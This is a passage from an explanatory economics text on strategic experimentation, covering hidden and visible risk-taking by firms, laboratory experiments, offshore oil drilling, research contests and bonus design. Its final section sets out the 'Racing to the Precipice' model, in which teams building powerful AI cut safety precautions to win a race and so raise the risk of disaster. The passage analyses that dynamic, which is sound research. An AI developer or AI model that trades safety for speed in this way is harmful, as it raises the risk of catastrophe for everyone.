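A firm therefore does worse by mixing the two processes than by using one or the other. Its best plan is always to use only the safe process until some date and then only the new one, unless there is a breakdown.

### How the random date arises

Neither fixed dates nor partial use can be an equilibrium, so each firm has to choose its start date at random and keep it secret. Each firm's probabilities must make the other firm indifferent among the dates it might draw.

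For a firm that is still waiting, let x be the probability that the other firm has started, given that the process is dangerous and nothing has happened yet. The waiting firm's log-odds of danger fall at rate x, because a dangerous process breaks down at rate 1 if the other firm is using it and cannot break down otherwise.

A firm that is indifferent about when to start must find the gain and loss from starting exactly equal throughout the period, so

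D = 1 − 1/(γ × odds).

Silence lowers the odds, which makes starting more attractive. To offset this, D has to fall, meaning that if the process is dangerous, somebody else must be likely to find out sooner. The other firm must therefore become more likely to have started. From one moment to the next, D changes at the rate

D′ = (1 + x + r)D − 1,

because a breakdown can come from the firm's own use, at rate 1, or from the other firm's, at rate x. Combining the two equations gives

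x = (1 + r)/(γ × odds) − r.

At even odds, x is 1.1/4 − 0.1 = 0.175, so each firm must start at once with a probability of 0.175. After that, the waiting firm's odds of danger follow the path

odds at time t = 2.75 − 1.75e^(0.1t).

They reach 0.477 at t = 2.61. No firm waits beyond this date, because by then its belief is 0.32 and it would want to start even if the other firm were certainly using the process.

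The last step is to turn x into a distribution of starting dates. If the process is dangerous, the probability that the other firm has had no breakdown by time t is the waiting firm's odds at t divided by its odds at the start. In a share 1 − x of these cases, the other firm has not started. Multiplying the two gives the probability that a firm's date is later than t:

(odds at t / starting odds) × (1 − x).

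Just before the last date, this is 0.477 × 0.524 = 0.25. Each firm therefore waits until 2.61 with probability 0.25, and the remaining 0.575 is spread over the dates in between. The table shows how the firms' beliefs change if no breakdown occurs.

| Time | Probability that a firm's date has come | Belief of a firm still waiting | Belief of a firm that started at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
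| 1 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Just before 2.61 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Bonatti and Hörner proved that this is the only symmetric equilibrium, and that with two players it is the only equilibrium. They leave open whether larger groups also have asymmetric equilibria. Unlike in the project game, one player cannot take on the whole task while the other does nothing, because a player who is supposed to go first can always secretly wait for the other.

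### Two readings of the same silence

If a firm has waited for 2.61 units of time without hearing of a breakdown, the process may be harmless, or the other firm may have been waiting too. The firm's belief that the process is harmful would be 0.07 if it knew that the other had started at once, and still 0.5 if it knew that the other had not started at all. Because it doesn't know what the other did, its belief is 0.32. The silence also raises the probability it gives to the other firm waiting until the last date, from 0.25 at the beginning to 0.34.

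A firm that started at once has more evidence. It has used the process for 2.61 units of time without a breakdown, which is strong evidence whatever the other firm was doing. The firm's belief is 0.03.

The firms' beliefs differ because each has private knowledge of its own past choices. Neither has made a mistake, and they agree on all public facts. Each knows that the other may hold a different belief, but not what that belief is, because it depends on a date that only the other firm knows.

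The disagreement continues after the last date. By then both firms know that both are using the process, but neither knows when the other began. If one started at 0 and the other at 2.61, their log-odds remain 2.61 apart as long as no breakdown occurs, although both beliefs gradually approach zero. A breakdown ends the disagreement at once because it proves that the process is dangerous.

Bonatti and Hörner found that the scattered dates themselves make players worse off, beyond the harm from taking too little risk overall. Any player would be better off knowing when the others had actually started, if the others' plans stayed the same.

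### Why more firms learn more slowly

The formula for x gives the total that a waiting firm needs to expect from all the others. With five firms, that total is split among four others instead of coming from one, so each firm starts at once with a probability of only 0.04. Each waits until the last date with a probability of 0.60, and that date moves from 2.61 to 3.32.

If the process is dangerous, the chance that somebody discovers this within one unit of time is 33% with two firms and 22% with five. A single firm would have a 63% chance, because it has nobody to wait for and would start at once. The group of five learns faster once all its members are using the process, and it overtakes the pair after about 3.8 units of time.

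Adding firms to a group doesn't make any of them better off either. If a firm that always uses the safe process has an average cost of 1, the expected average cost in the example is 0.682 for a lone firm and 0.650 for each member of a group, whether the group has two firms or fifty. Group size doesn't matter because every firm must be willing to start immediately, which at even odds fixes D at 0.75 for any number of firms. A firm that starts immediately has no cost if the process is harmless. If the process is dangerous, the firm has a cost of 1 plus an extra 4 over a discounted time of 0.75, which averages 1.3 over the whole future at a discount rate of 0.1. At even odds, the expected average cost is half of 1.3, or 0.65.

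The team optimum, meanwhile, improves with every additional firm. If all firms started immediately, each would expect 0.595 in a group of two and 0.539 in a group of five. Free-riding therefore wastes more as the group grows. The same is true in the project game, but there the members of a larger team are better off.

### Why it helps to see each other

Keller and Rady studied the same kind of game with visible actions. In their version, the firms always share one belief, and partial use is possible in equilibrium because each firm reacts to what it sees the other do.

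A firm using the process partially must find that its own use is worth exactly what it costs at the moment, which is 5q − 1 per unit of time. It gets the same benefit from the other firm's use without paying for it. Its saving compared with always using the safe process therefore equals what it gets from the others, so in a symmetric equilibrium with n firms each one's level of use is

(1 − C) / [(n − 1)(5q − 1)],

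where C is the average cost it expects. With two firms at even odds, C is 0.613, and each begins at 0.387/1.5 = 0.26 of full use. Their confidence grows as long as nothing goes wrong, and both reach full use after 0.80 units of time. If the process is dangerous, their chance of discovering it within one unit is 68%, about twice as high as when their choices are hidden. The firms are also willing to begin at any belief below 0.76, compared with 0.73 in the hidden case.

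To see how visibility changes incentives, suppose that each of the two firms should have used the process for 0.3 units by now, but one openly did nothing. If both had done their part and nothing had gone wrong, their shared belief would have fallen to 0.35, and each would now use the process at 0.75 of its capacity. Because one firm held back, the belief is 0.43, and the other firm uses the process at only 0.43 of its capacity, so the firm that held back gets less information from it. If a firm instead does more than its share and nothing goes wrong, the other uses the process more, and the first firm learns more from it.

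In the project game, openly holding back makes teammates work harder. Participants in both games become more active when they are more optimistic. Working on a doubtful project without success makes them less optimistic, while using a risky process without a breakdown makes them more optimistic.

In the good-news case, visibility is harmful even when players don't share the reward. Bonatti and Hörner considered a version of the slot-machine game, in which players keep their own winnings, with actions hidden. The players would experiment at full speed until they reached the lone player's threshold, whereas with visible actions they slow down before reaching it.

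Visibility also allows one firm to go first. In the example, A can use the process alone until their shared belief reaches 0.32, after which B joins. A cannot gain by waiting, because B would see that nobody had tested the process and wouldn't start. A's expected cost is 0.643 and B's is 0.578. Even A, which takes the early risk, has a lower expected cost than the 0.650 it would have if choices were hidden.

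On average, this arrangement costs slightly less than the symmetric equilibrium, at 0.611 compared with 0.613. If the firms start out more optimistic, with a belief of 0.36, it costs slightly more, at 0.433 compared with 0.429. Keller and Rady also found no general ranking, whereas in the good-news game taking turns always beats the symmetric equilibrium on average. They also found that when firms take turns, the one that sits out the most dangerous early stage can be worse off. It has to take over later, once the first firm's good luck has made the process look safer, and the first firm can then sit back for longer.

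The table shows each firm's expected cost in the symmetric equilibria, starting from even odds.

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Always using the safe process | 1 | 1 |
| Working alone | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Hidden choices | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Visible choices | 0.613 | 0.592 |
| Team optimum | 0.595 | 0.539 |

Bonatti and Hörner proved that this ranking of hidden choices, visible choices and the team optimum holds in general. When choices are visible, members also do better in a larger group, although the improvement has a limit. In the example, the cost never falls below 0.58, however many firms there are, while firms that knew from the start whether the process was dangerous would expect a cost of 0.5.

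Information from outside the group can still do harm. Keller and Rady showed that firms would refuse free evidence that could shift their belief only slightly, over part of the range where they use the process partially. The evidence would help each firm choose, but it would also change how much the others experiment, and on average the harm from that change outweighs the benefit.

### Coordinating the dates without revealing them

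Firms may be unwilling to open their plants to one another. Bonatti and Hörner asked whether a neutral go-between, such as a trade association, could help just by privately advising each player when to start. The go-between has no special knowledge of the technology and no power to enforce the advice.

Such advice can help by bringing the firms' starting dates closer together. Suppose that one firm starts immediately and the other starts at 2.61. Their average cost is 0.649. If a coin toss instead decides whether both start immediately or both start at 2.61, their average cost is 0.642. Each firm is as likely to start early as before, but it no longer takes the risk alone while the other waits.

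If the go-between matched the dates perfectly, the firms would stop following the advice. A firm told to start now would infer that the other had probably been told the same, and would then prefer to wait and watch. Bonatti and Hörner showed that both firms would still follow the advice if the dates were matched slightly, and that this lowers their costs. They proved this for one way of linking the dates, in a version of the model where firms learn a little even when everyone plays safe. They could not find the best scheme. Whatever the go-between says, no firm will start at a belief above 0.73 or keep waiting at one below 0.32.

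Payments between players can do more. In a 2015 version of the paper, Bonatti and Hörner showed that a suitable agreement to share the cost of breakdowns achieves the team optimum, whether or not players can see each other's actions. In the example, when both firms are using a dangerous process, a breakdown at one saves the other 4 per unit of time over an average discounted wait of 0.476, or 1.90 in all. If the other firm has to pay exactly that amount, 38% of the damage, to the firm that had the breakdown, each firm takes full account of what its own experiment is worth to the other. Both then start at once whenever their belief is below 0.84, and neither starts above it.

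A subsidy from outside the group can also encourage firms to take more risk, but Bonatti and Hörner note that it leaves them uncoordinated. The sharing agreement needs no inspections, since breakdowns are already public, but the firms must agree in advance on what a warning is worth.

### If others are harmed, nobody recovers or the news is hidden

These results, including the conclusion that firms take too little risk, depend on the assumption that a breakdown hurts only the firm that suffers it. Suppose that each breakdown also cost the other firm 20. The two should then start only at beliefs below 0.47, so at even odds they should not use the new process. But a firm that expected the other not to start would still start at any belief below 0.73, because it does not bear the other firm's losses. Firms would then take too much risk, and encouraging them to start sooner would make the problem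 worse.

The model also assumes that everyone survives to use what they have learned. A firm in the example would start alone at a belief of 0.73 only because it can return to the safe process after one breakdown. If it had to choose a process permanently, it would adopt the new one only at beliefs below 0.2. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms for which neither assumption holds. A single disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so neither can use a breakdown as a warning.

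A failure does not always prove that the technology is dangerous. Keller and Rady also solved the visible game for the case in which a harmless technology occasionally breaks down, so that optimistic players may carry on after a failure. Bonatti and Hörner could not fully analyse the hidden version but expect it to produce more disagreement. If breakdowns are ten times as frequent when the process is dangerous, one breakdown multiplies the odds of danger by ten. The belief of the firm that started early would rise from 0.03 to about 0.26, and that of the firm that waited from 0.32 to about 0.83. The first firm might reasonably continue with the process while the second gave it up.

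Finally, every breakdown in the model is public. If firms can conceal some of them, silence may also mean that a firm had a breakdown and hid it. Suppose that half of all breakdowns stay secret, and that a firm quietly returns to the safe process after a secret one. A firm that starts at even odds and only watches the other could then never lower its belief that the process is dangerous below one third, however long the silence lasted, because a dangerous process would also produce lasting silence half the time. That is still above 0.32, the belief at which a firm in the original example would join another already using the process.

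## Evidence from laboratories, oil fields and technology adoption

Hidden effort is hard to study in the field because researchers usually can't see it either. In a laboratory, an experimenter can record everyone's effort and decide who else sees it. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (2025), Brütt did this with teams that shared a prize. The experiment comes closest to a direct test of Bonatti and Hörner's 2011 model, which predicted that participants would leave most of their work until late in the game. Participants did most of it early.

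### Hidden effort and a shared prize

In Brütt's experiment, two students had two stages to complete a project that had an even chance of being feasible. In each stage, each student chose an effort between 0% and 100%. Each extra bit of effort cost more than the last, so half effort cost €0.50 and full effort cost €2. If the project was feasible, it succeeded with a probability equal to the pair's average effort. A success ended the project and paid each student €13.

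The experiment took place online in 2020 with 384 students, who each played 30 rounds with changing partners. Half of them worked on joint projects. Of these, half could not see their partner's effort, while the rest saw their partner's first-stage effort before choosing their own for the second stage. The remaining students each had their own project, but a success in either project still paid both partners.

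Theory predicts that students on a joint project will hold back at first, and more so if effort is visible, for the same reasons as in the project game. The team would do best if both students worked at full effort in the first stage, which would settle whether the project was feasible. The table shows the average effort on joint projects.

| | First stage | Second stage, if the first failed |
|---|---|---|
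| Hidden effort, predicted | 34% | 65% |
| Hidden effort, observed | 61% | 34% |
| Visible effort, predicted | 10% | 77% |
| Visible effort, observed | 71% | 27% |
| Team optimum | 100% | 0% |

The students in Brütt's experiment started much sooner than predicted, but they also did much less in the second stage, so they did not work more overall. If everyone had chosen the average effort in each stage, a feasible project with hidden effort would have succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 77% in the predicted equilibrium. Each student would have expected to gain €3.92 after the cost of effort, slightly less than the €4.07 predicted and well below the €4.50 available at the team optimum. Brütt concludes that teams largely overcome the free-riding problem, but these results show only that they did not procrastinate as predicted.

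Making effort visible also had the opposite effect from the one predicted, raising first-stage effort by about 10 percentage points. If visibility made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so this result alone is not conclusive. The evidence is stronger when Brütt includes the students with separate projects, who also worked harder when their partner could see their effort.

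The students took the bad news into account. After a failed first stage with hidden effort, they put the chance that the project was feasible at 32% on average, compared with the 27% that Bayes' rule gives based on their own effort and their guess about their partner's. More pessimistic students also worked less. With hidden effort, a belief one percentage point lower went with 0.54 points less effort in the second stage. If students cared only about their own earnings, the response would have been about three times as strong, because the effort that maximizes their earnings in that stage is 1.6 times their belief.

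When effort was visible, students expected their own failed work to discourage their partner, but they worked hard anyway. Brütt found no sign that they rewarded or punished a partner within a round. However, students who had seen high effort in earlier rounds tended to work harder later, and effort varied less within groups when it was visible. Brütt suggests that people set an example and that a norm of hard work develops, although the experiment did not measure norms directly. Partners always came from the same group of six, so students met repeatedly, which may have helped such a norm spread.

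The argument that monitoring can harm a team depends on members responding only to what effort reveals about the project, but Brütt's students also responded to what they had seen other people do.

The experiment did not test other predictions of the 2011 model. The game had only two stages, so it could not show effort dwindling gradually, and it was played only in pairs, so it could not show whether larger teams take longer. The cost of effort was also nonlinear, whereas the 2011 model assumes it is linear.

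### Visible choices and separate winnings

Other experiments resemble the slot-machine game more than the joint project. The players can see each other's choices and results, and each keeps their own winnings, so they can free-ride only on information.

In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) tested whether people know when to rely on somebody else. The 52 players played 20 rounds in pairs. In each round, they chose twice between a sure payment and three draws from an urn of red and blue balls. Each red ball drawn paid $5, but nobody knew how many of the balls were red. The sure payment was $4, $8 or $12, and each player knew both their own amount and their partner's.

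If every share of red balls is equally likely, three draws are worth $7.50 on average, so drawing in the first period costs a player with a sure payment of $8 an average of 50 cents. But she can use the result to decide whether to draw again in the second period, and this information is worth $1.25. She should therefore draw if nobody else will. If her partner draws, she gets the information free and her own draws would add only about 14 cents to its value, so she should take the $8 and watch her partner's results.

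A partner with a sure payment of $4 should always draw in the first period, and 95% did. A partner with $12 should never draw, and only 2% did. Players with $8 drew 22% of the time when their partner had $4 and 47% of the time when their partner had $12, while the theory predicts 0% and 100%. They relied on their partner more when the partner had reason to draw, but when the partner had none, they still failed to gather the information themselves more than half the time. In the published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (2016), Boyce and colleagues attribute the shortfall to mistakes and somewhat pessimistic starting beliefs, rather than to a dislike of risk.

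In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) studied a longer game based directly on the model of Keller and colleagues. They recruited 100 people in Sydney and put them in groups of two or three. Each person could switch at any time between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky machine, which had an even chance of being good. Good machines paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds on average, and bad ones paid nothing. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average.

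In half the groups, the machines were either all good or all bad, so players could learn from each other. In the other groups, each machine's quality was independent, so players could learn nothing useful from watching each other. Hoelzemann and Klein compared the two kinds of group at the same beliefs to separate free-riding from discouragement. At beliefs between 0.23 and about 0.35, where someone playing alone should still use the risky machine, players used it 51% of the time if they could learn from each other and 78% if they could not. A dislike of risk or difficulty with probabilities would affect both kinds of group, so neither can easily explain the gap.

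Some of this free-riding exceeded what the theory predicts. Players who could learn from each other also used the risky machine less when their beliefs were optimistic enough to make it the best choice whatever the others did. At those beliefs, players in pairs used it 68% of the time, compared with 90% for players who could learn only from their own machine.

As in Brütt's experiment, people became less active as bad news accumulated, but not by as much as they should have. Nobody should use the risky machine at beliefs below 0.23, but in one of the games that lasted long enough to reach such beliefs, players in pairs still used it 51% of the time if they could learn from each other and 66% if they could not. But the evidence on persistence is mixed. Hoelzemann and Klein cite an experiment by Hudja and Woods in which people playing alone explored less than predicted, while Brütt cites one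 by Kwon in which groups continued at more pessimistic beliefs than the theory predicts.

Hoelzemann and Klein's players also did not coordinate on the best equilibrium, in which everyone uses the risky machine until their belief falls to 0.23 and then stops. Before the first success, exactly one player was using the risky machine 63% of the time in pairs whose members could learn from each other, and 20% of the time in the other pairs. Players also switched back and forth often, as they do in equilibria where people take turns. Seeing each other's effort therefore did not lead these groups to the equilibrium that punishment could in theory support.

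None of these three experiments varied the deadline to test its effect. The games run by Brütt and by Boyce and colleagues always ended after the second choice, and Hoelzemann and Klein's players never knew when a game would end.

### Neighbouring oil leases

Firms exploring for oil offshore can learn from their neighbours and face a strict deadline. For decades, the United States government has sold the right to look for oil in tracts of the Gulf of Mexico that average about 5,000 acres. Tracts in the same area often share geological features, so a firm can learn about its own prospects from a neighbour's well. A firm that has not begun exploratory drilling after five years loses the lease.

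Suppose two firms own neighbouring tracts, and there is a 50% chance that both contain oil and a 50% chance that neither does. A well costs $10 million, and the oil in a tract is worth $30 million. A firm that drills first expects to gain $5 million. A firm that waits for its neighbour's result expects to gain $10 million, because it drills only if there is oil.

If the firms discount the future at 10% a year, waiting costs each of them $0.5 million a year. In the symmetric equilibrium, each therefore drills at a rate of 10% a year, which is just enough to make the other indifferent between drilling and waiting. There is an 18% chance that at least one firm drills in the first year. There is a 37% chance that neither has drilled as the fifth year ends, in which case both drill at the same time, before either can learn from the other. A single owner of both tracts would drill one immediately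 and the other only if the first contained oil. That owner would expect to gain $15 million, compared with $10 million for the two firms combined.

Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, examined whether firms act separately or cooperate when exploring "wildcat" tracts, which are in areas without earlier drilling. For leases sold between 1954 and 1980, they calculated how likely firms were to start drilling in each year of the lease, and what influenced that decision. They found that models in which firms act separately were reasonably accurate and described the data better than models in which firms cooperate.

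In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson (2024) estimated how much such waiting costs. He used data on UK offshore exploration to build a model in which firms choose between drilling now and waiting to learn from competitors, then simulated different rules. In the simulations, the industry's surplus was 52% higher when firms had no incentive to free-ride, and 24% higher when information flowed perfectly between them. These figures depend on how well the model captures what firms would do under untried rules.

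The simulations also showed a tradeoff between encouraging exploration and sharing its results. Firms explore more when they have stronger property rights over the data from their wells. But if they keep the data to themselves, other firms may drill wells that the data would have shown to be pointless.

Both studies support the idea that firms wait for information that others pay to produce. They provide much less evidence about hidden effort, because a drilling rig is hard to hide. Each firm also keeps the oil it finds, so a neighbour's success does not directly earn it money or end its own search.

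### Uneven adoption of new technologies

The evidence is much less direct for the 2017 model, in which identical firms adopt a risky process at different times. Bonatti and Hörner cite a 2007 study by Skinner and Staiger, who found that American states adopted hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers (a type of heart drug) at different rates. Skinner and Staiger suggested that barriers to information might be one reason. Bonatti and Hörner also cite Covert (2015), who studied hydraulic fracturing and documented frictions in how drilling companies learn how their inputs affect oil production.

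Bonatti and Hörner describe this evidence as broadly consistent with their model, but it is also consistent with many other explanations. States differ in their soil, wages and hospitals, so they might adopt the same technology at different times even if everyone had the same information. And a company may be slow to learn about fracturing because the results are hard to interpret, rather than because it is waiting for a competitor to take the first risk.

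None of the laboratory and field studies described here directly tests the 2017 model. A direct test would have to check both the scattered dates and the disagreement that follows from them. Adoption dates alone cannot show the disagreement because they do not include what people believed. An experimenter could ask participants what they believe, as Brütt did in a game where the news is a breakdown instead of a success.

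Bonatti and Hörner also note that some regulators encourage companies to share their choices as well as their results. Oil drilling regulations, for example, encourage companies to share what inputs they use for fracturing. This fits the model's conclusion that visible choices help when the news is bad, although regulators may have other reasons, such as protecting public safety.

### Other reasons for late effort

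People may leave their work until just before a deadline for at least three reasons that also apply to someone working alone.

One is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to the present. Suppose a report takes 10 hours to write today, 11 tomorrow and 12 the day after, and its author counts an hour of future work as only 0.8 of an hour today. Writing it tomorrow then feels like 8.8 hours of work, so she puts it off. Tomorrow she will compare 11 hours with 9.6 and put it off again, until the deadline forces her to write it. Unlike the procrastinating researcher in the project game, she fails to follow her own plan.

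Waiting can also be valuable because it keeps a choice open. Suppose a firm knows that its tract contains oil worth $12 million at today's price, and that a well costs $10 million. Next year, the oil is equally likely to be worth $16 million or $8 million. Drilling now gains $2 million. If the firm waits, it can drill if the price rises and leave the oil in the ground if it falls, which gains $3 million on average, or $2.7 million after discounting at 10%. It should therefore wait even if it has no neighbours to learn from. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open an option value, and it can also produce a rush of drilling as leases expire.

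The third explanation is the rising cost of working faster, which causes the last-minute rush in Külpmann's model.

The most useful comparison is between a team member and someone who works alone on the same task, with the same deadline and personal reward. If the person working alone delays just as long, teammates are not the cause. Hoelzemann and Klein made a similar comparison when they varied only whether players could learn from each other. For oil leases, researchers could compare tracts whose neighbours belong to other firms with tracts whose neighbours belong to the same firm. Owners in both groups may wait for a better price, but only those in the first group can free-ride on a competitor's well.

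Other comparisons can separate the explanations that remain:

- People who know they are present-biased may want to bind themselves to an earlier date, even if nobody else hears about it. A member of the team in the project game would gain nothing from such a private promise, because she already follows the plan she prefers and her teammates would not respond.
- If firms are waiting because of option value, they should wait longer when prices are more uncertain, whether or not they have neighbours.
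- An experimenter can remove the effect of rising costs by charging the same amount for every unit of effort. A person working alone who still rushes at the end must then have another reason.

Brütt's experiment provides little evidence about present bias because both stages took place within minutes of each other. The same is true of most laboratory games, while people in the field may have weeks or years to put things off.

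A more direct test of the 2011 model's explanation would be to give the whole prize to the person who succeeds, which is the remedy for procrastination in the project game. Members who had been waiting for a teammate should then start at once. Those who delay because of present bias, option value or the burden of working fast would still have those reasons.

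## Teammates who are also rivals

In the project game, a researcher gains as much from a teammate's success as from her own, so she waits. Paying only the person who succeeds removes her reason to wait. But people who gain only by coming first may continue with a poor project for fear that a rival will win, and they may skip safety precautions that slow them down.

### Contests that keep successes secret

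In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. A sponsor like this needs only one solution and has a limited prize. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) asked how the sponsor should divide the prize and what it should tell contestants about each other's results. In their model, the problem may be impossible to solve, effort is hidden, and only the sponsor and the successful contestant see a success. Contestants do not discount the future, and the sponsor wants to maximize the chance of at least one success.

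The obvious design is to give the whole prize to the first person who succeeds and announce the success at once. Suppose that the prize is 1, each unit of effort costs 0.2, and two contestants start out believing there is a 0.5 chance that the project can succeed. Neither gains by waiting, so both work at full effort until that belief falls to 0.2. The chance that one of them succeeds is 0.375. Halac and colleagues proved that if the sponsor announces every success immediately, no other division of the prize gives a higher chance of success.

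The sponsor can do better by changing both rules together, keeping all successes secret until a closing date and then splitting the prize equally among those who succeeded. Unlike an equal split among all team members, this gives nothing to a contestant who has not succeeded.

To see why this works, consider a contestant who has worked for 0.69 units of time without success. In the public contest, she would give up at this point, because she would know that her rival had failed too. In the secret contest, she has to consider two possibilities:

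- With probability 5/6, her rival has also failed. The belief based on both their failures would be 0.2, so another unit of work is worth 0.2, exactly its cost.
- With probability 1/6, her rival has succeeded. The problem is then certainly solvable, and a success would earn her half the prize, so another unit of work is worth 0.5.

On average, another unit of work is worth 0.25, so she continues. In equilibrium, both contestants work for up to 0.92 units of time, and the chance of at least one success rises to 0.42. The sponsor benefits because contestants keep working when both have failed, which they would not do if each knew the other had failed too.

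The table shows the chance of success under each combination of rules.

| | Whole prize to the first | Prize split among all who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes announced at once | 0.375 | at most 0.375 |
| Successes kept secret | 0.344 | 0.420 |

Secrecy alone makes things worse, because a contestant fears her rival has already won the whole prize. Splitting the prize without secrecy does not help either. A contestant who hears of her rival's success may work for the other half, but by then the sponsor has its solution.

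With two contestants, the secret contest is better whenever a unit of work on a solvable problem is worth more than it costs, even if the reward is only half the prize. With more contestants, the sponsor may eventually need to reveal that some have succeeded. In the example, a fifth of the prize just covers the cost of effort. If there are ten contestants, the sponsor should wait until five have succeeded before announcing it, since nobody would want to work for a sixth of the prize. Halac and colleagues proved that this kind of rule is best among contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one, provided that all contestants follow the same plan.

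Adding contestants can also raise the chance of success. In the secret contest, the chance rises from 0.42 with two contestants to 0.44 with five, while in the public winner-takes-all contest it stays at 0.375 for any number. In one of the paper's examples, however, the chance is highest with three contestants and falls as more join.

In the example, a contestant who solves the problem has no reason to tell his rival. If she knew it was solvable, she would be more eager to solve it too and take half his prize. The entrepreneurs who hid their successes before a deadline also stayed silent because of how the other person would respond, but they wanted their partner to keep working, whereas this contestant would rather his rival stopped.

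The disadvantage of the secret contest is duplicated work. If the problem is solvable, there is a 36% chance that both contestants solve it. Counting the cost of effort, the secret contest is better for society in this example only if a solution is worth at least about twice the prize. Secrecy also has no benefit if everyone already knows that the problem is solvable, because there is then no bad news to hide.

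### What a manager has to pay

A contest sponsor with a fixed prize can only decide how to divide it, but a manager can also decide how much to pay. The manager in Moroni's model offers a bonus to whoever completes a task, and has to pay procrastination rents so that workers don't delay. If there is more than one task, she may also have to pay extra to prevent free-riding.

To see how large procrastination rents can be, suppose a project is worth 1 to the manager. A single worker initially believes there is a 0.5 chance that the project can succeed, bears a cost of 0.2 per unit of effort and does not discount the future. When her belief is p, a bonus of 0.2/p makes a unit of work just worth doing. This bonus is 0.40 at the start and 0.74 after one unit of work has failed. But if the manager raises the bonus this way, the worker can idle until it reaches 0.74. Her belief is still 0.5 because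 she has not tried and failed, so a unit of work is then worth 0.37 to her, nearly double its cost.

To prevent this, the manager has to offer the same bonus throughout, high enough to pay for the last and least promising piece of work. To keep the worker going until the belief reaches 0.2, the efficient stopping point, she would have to offer a bonus of 1, which is the project's full value. She does best to offer 0.6 and end the project when the belief reaches 1/3, which lowers the chance of success from 0.375 to 0.25.

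Competition between workers reduces these rents. With two workers, the manager can start with a bonus of 0.52 and raise it to 0.70. Moroni found that a manager with n workers ends a single-task project after n/(n + 1) of the efficient amount of work. That fraction is half with one worker, two thirds with two and nine tenths with nine.

Free-riding arises when a project has two tasks and nobody can start the second until someone has completed the first. Whoever completes the first task earns a bonus, but colleagues also benefit because they can then try to earn a bonus on the second. Each worker is therefore tempted to leave the first task to somebody else.

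Moroni calls the extra pay that prevents this "public good rents". It equals what a worker could expect from the second task if she stopped working on the first and let her colleagues finish it. If her colleagues would complete a feasible first task with probability 0.6, and the second task would then be worth 0.1 to her, her reward for completing the first task has to rise by 0.06, ignoring discounting.

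The manager can reduce this payment by limiting what the others gain from the second task. Moroni finds that when the second task alone does not provide enough incentive to work on the first, whoever completes the first task should be allowed to work on the second up to the efficient stopping point. Colleagues have to stop sooner, and the longer the first task took, the less time they get. The manager prefers this to a larger cash bonus because a longer assignment rewards the successful worker and produces useful work. Moroni suggests that this may help explain why firms reward people with promotions.

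The manager may also treat two equally able workers differently from the start, keeping one off the first task so that the other has nobody to rely on.

The manager in Moroni's model prefers to announce successes at once, while the contest sponsor may prefer secrecy. Halac and colleagues attribute this difference to the manager's and sponsor's budgets. The manager can raise pay to keep people working, but a sponsor whose prize is small compared with the value of a solution cannot offer more. That sponsor may need to hide successes so that contestants don't become discouraged.

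### When a rival's success is a loss

A contestant who loses in these models wastes effort but is otherwise no worse off. A drug company whose rival discovers a better treatment may also lose existing sales. That risk gives it a reason to hurry and to continue research that is no longer worth its cost to the companies as a group.

Wu's rule for sharing credit, under which the losers get what they would have earned from ordinary work, applies here too. Suppose two companies each earn 1 a year from their current drugs, and give it up while they do full-time research on a new one. If the new drug is possible, one company working full-time needs two years on average to find it. Afterwards, the winner earns 2.4 a year and the loser 0.6. At a discount rate of 10%, the winner gains 14 in total and the loser loses 4, for a combined gain of 10.

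At a belief of p, a company doing research full-time has a p/2 chance per year of finding the drug. The research is worth its cost of 1 a year to the two companies together as long as 10 × p/2 is more than 1, so they should stop when the belief falls to 0.2. But a company that keeps the full 14 would continue until the belief falls to 0.14, even if its rival had already stopped. If the rival is still working, the fear of losing 4 can make the company continue even longer.

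Under Wu's rule, the winner pays the loser 4. This leaves the loser as well off as before the discovery, and the winner gains 10, which is also the two companies' combined gain. Neither company has reason to hope for or fear the other's success, so both work at full effort until their belief falls to 0.2. Wu proved that this is the only equilibrium, even if the companies cannot see each other's research.

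Sometimes the losers should pay the winner. In another of Wu's examples, several people are fishing in a lake that may have no fish. The first catch is good news for everyone, so each person is tempted to let the others try first. They can solve this if each person puts money into a pool that goes to whoever catches the first fish.

To enforce such payments, a regulator must know who made the discovery and how much income the others lost, and must be able to make the winner pay. It does not need to know when the research began or how much each company spent on it. The payments can work for companies of different sizes if each loser's compensation reflects its own lost income.

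### Races in which safety costs speed

Countries racing to build a new weapon have no regulator to make the winner compensate the loser. They may also be able to move faster by taking fewer precautions, and a resulting accident could harm everyone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this problem as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

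A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e is called "enmity". When e is 0, a team does not care whose AI succeeds, like the members of a team with a common prize. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The teams choose their safety levels without seeing each other's choices. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases that differ only in what teams know about capability. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1.5 and e is 1.

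**Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's.** If both teams choose the same safety level s, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/1.5. Winning is worth s, so this raises its expected payoff by sx/1.5. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by x/2. These are equal when s/1.5 = 1/2, so each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 0.25.

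**Each team knows only its own capability.** A weak team loses little by cutting safety, because the added risk matters only if it wins, which is unlikely. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 0.5.

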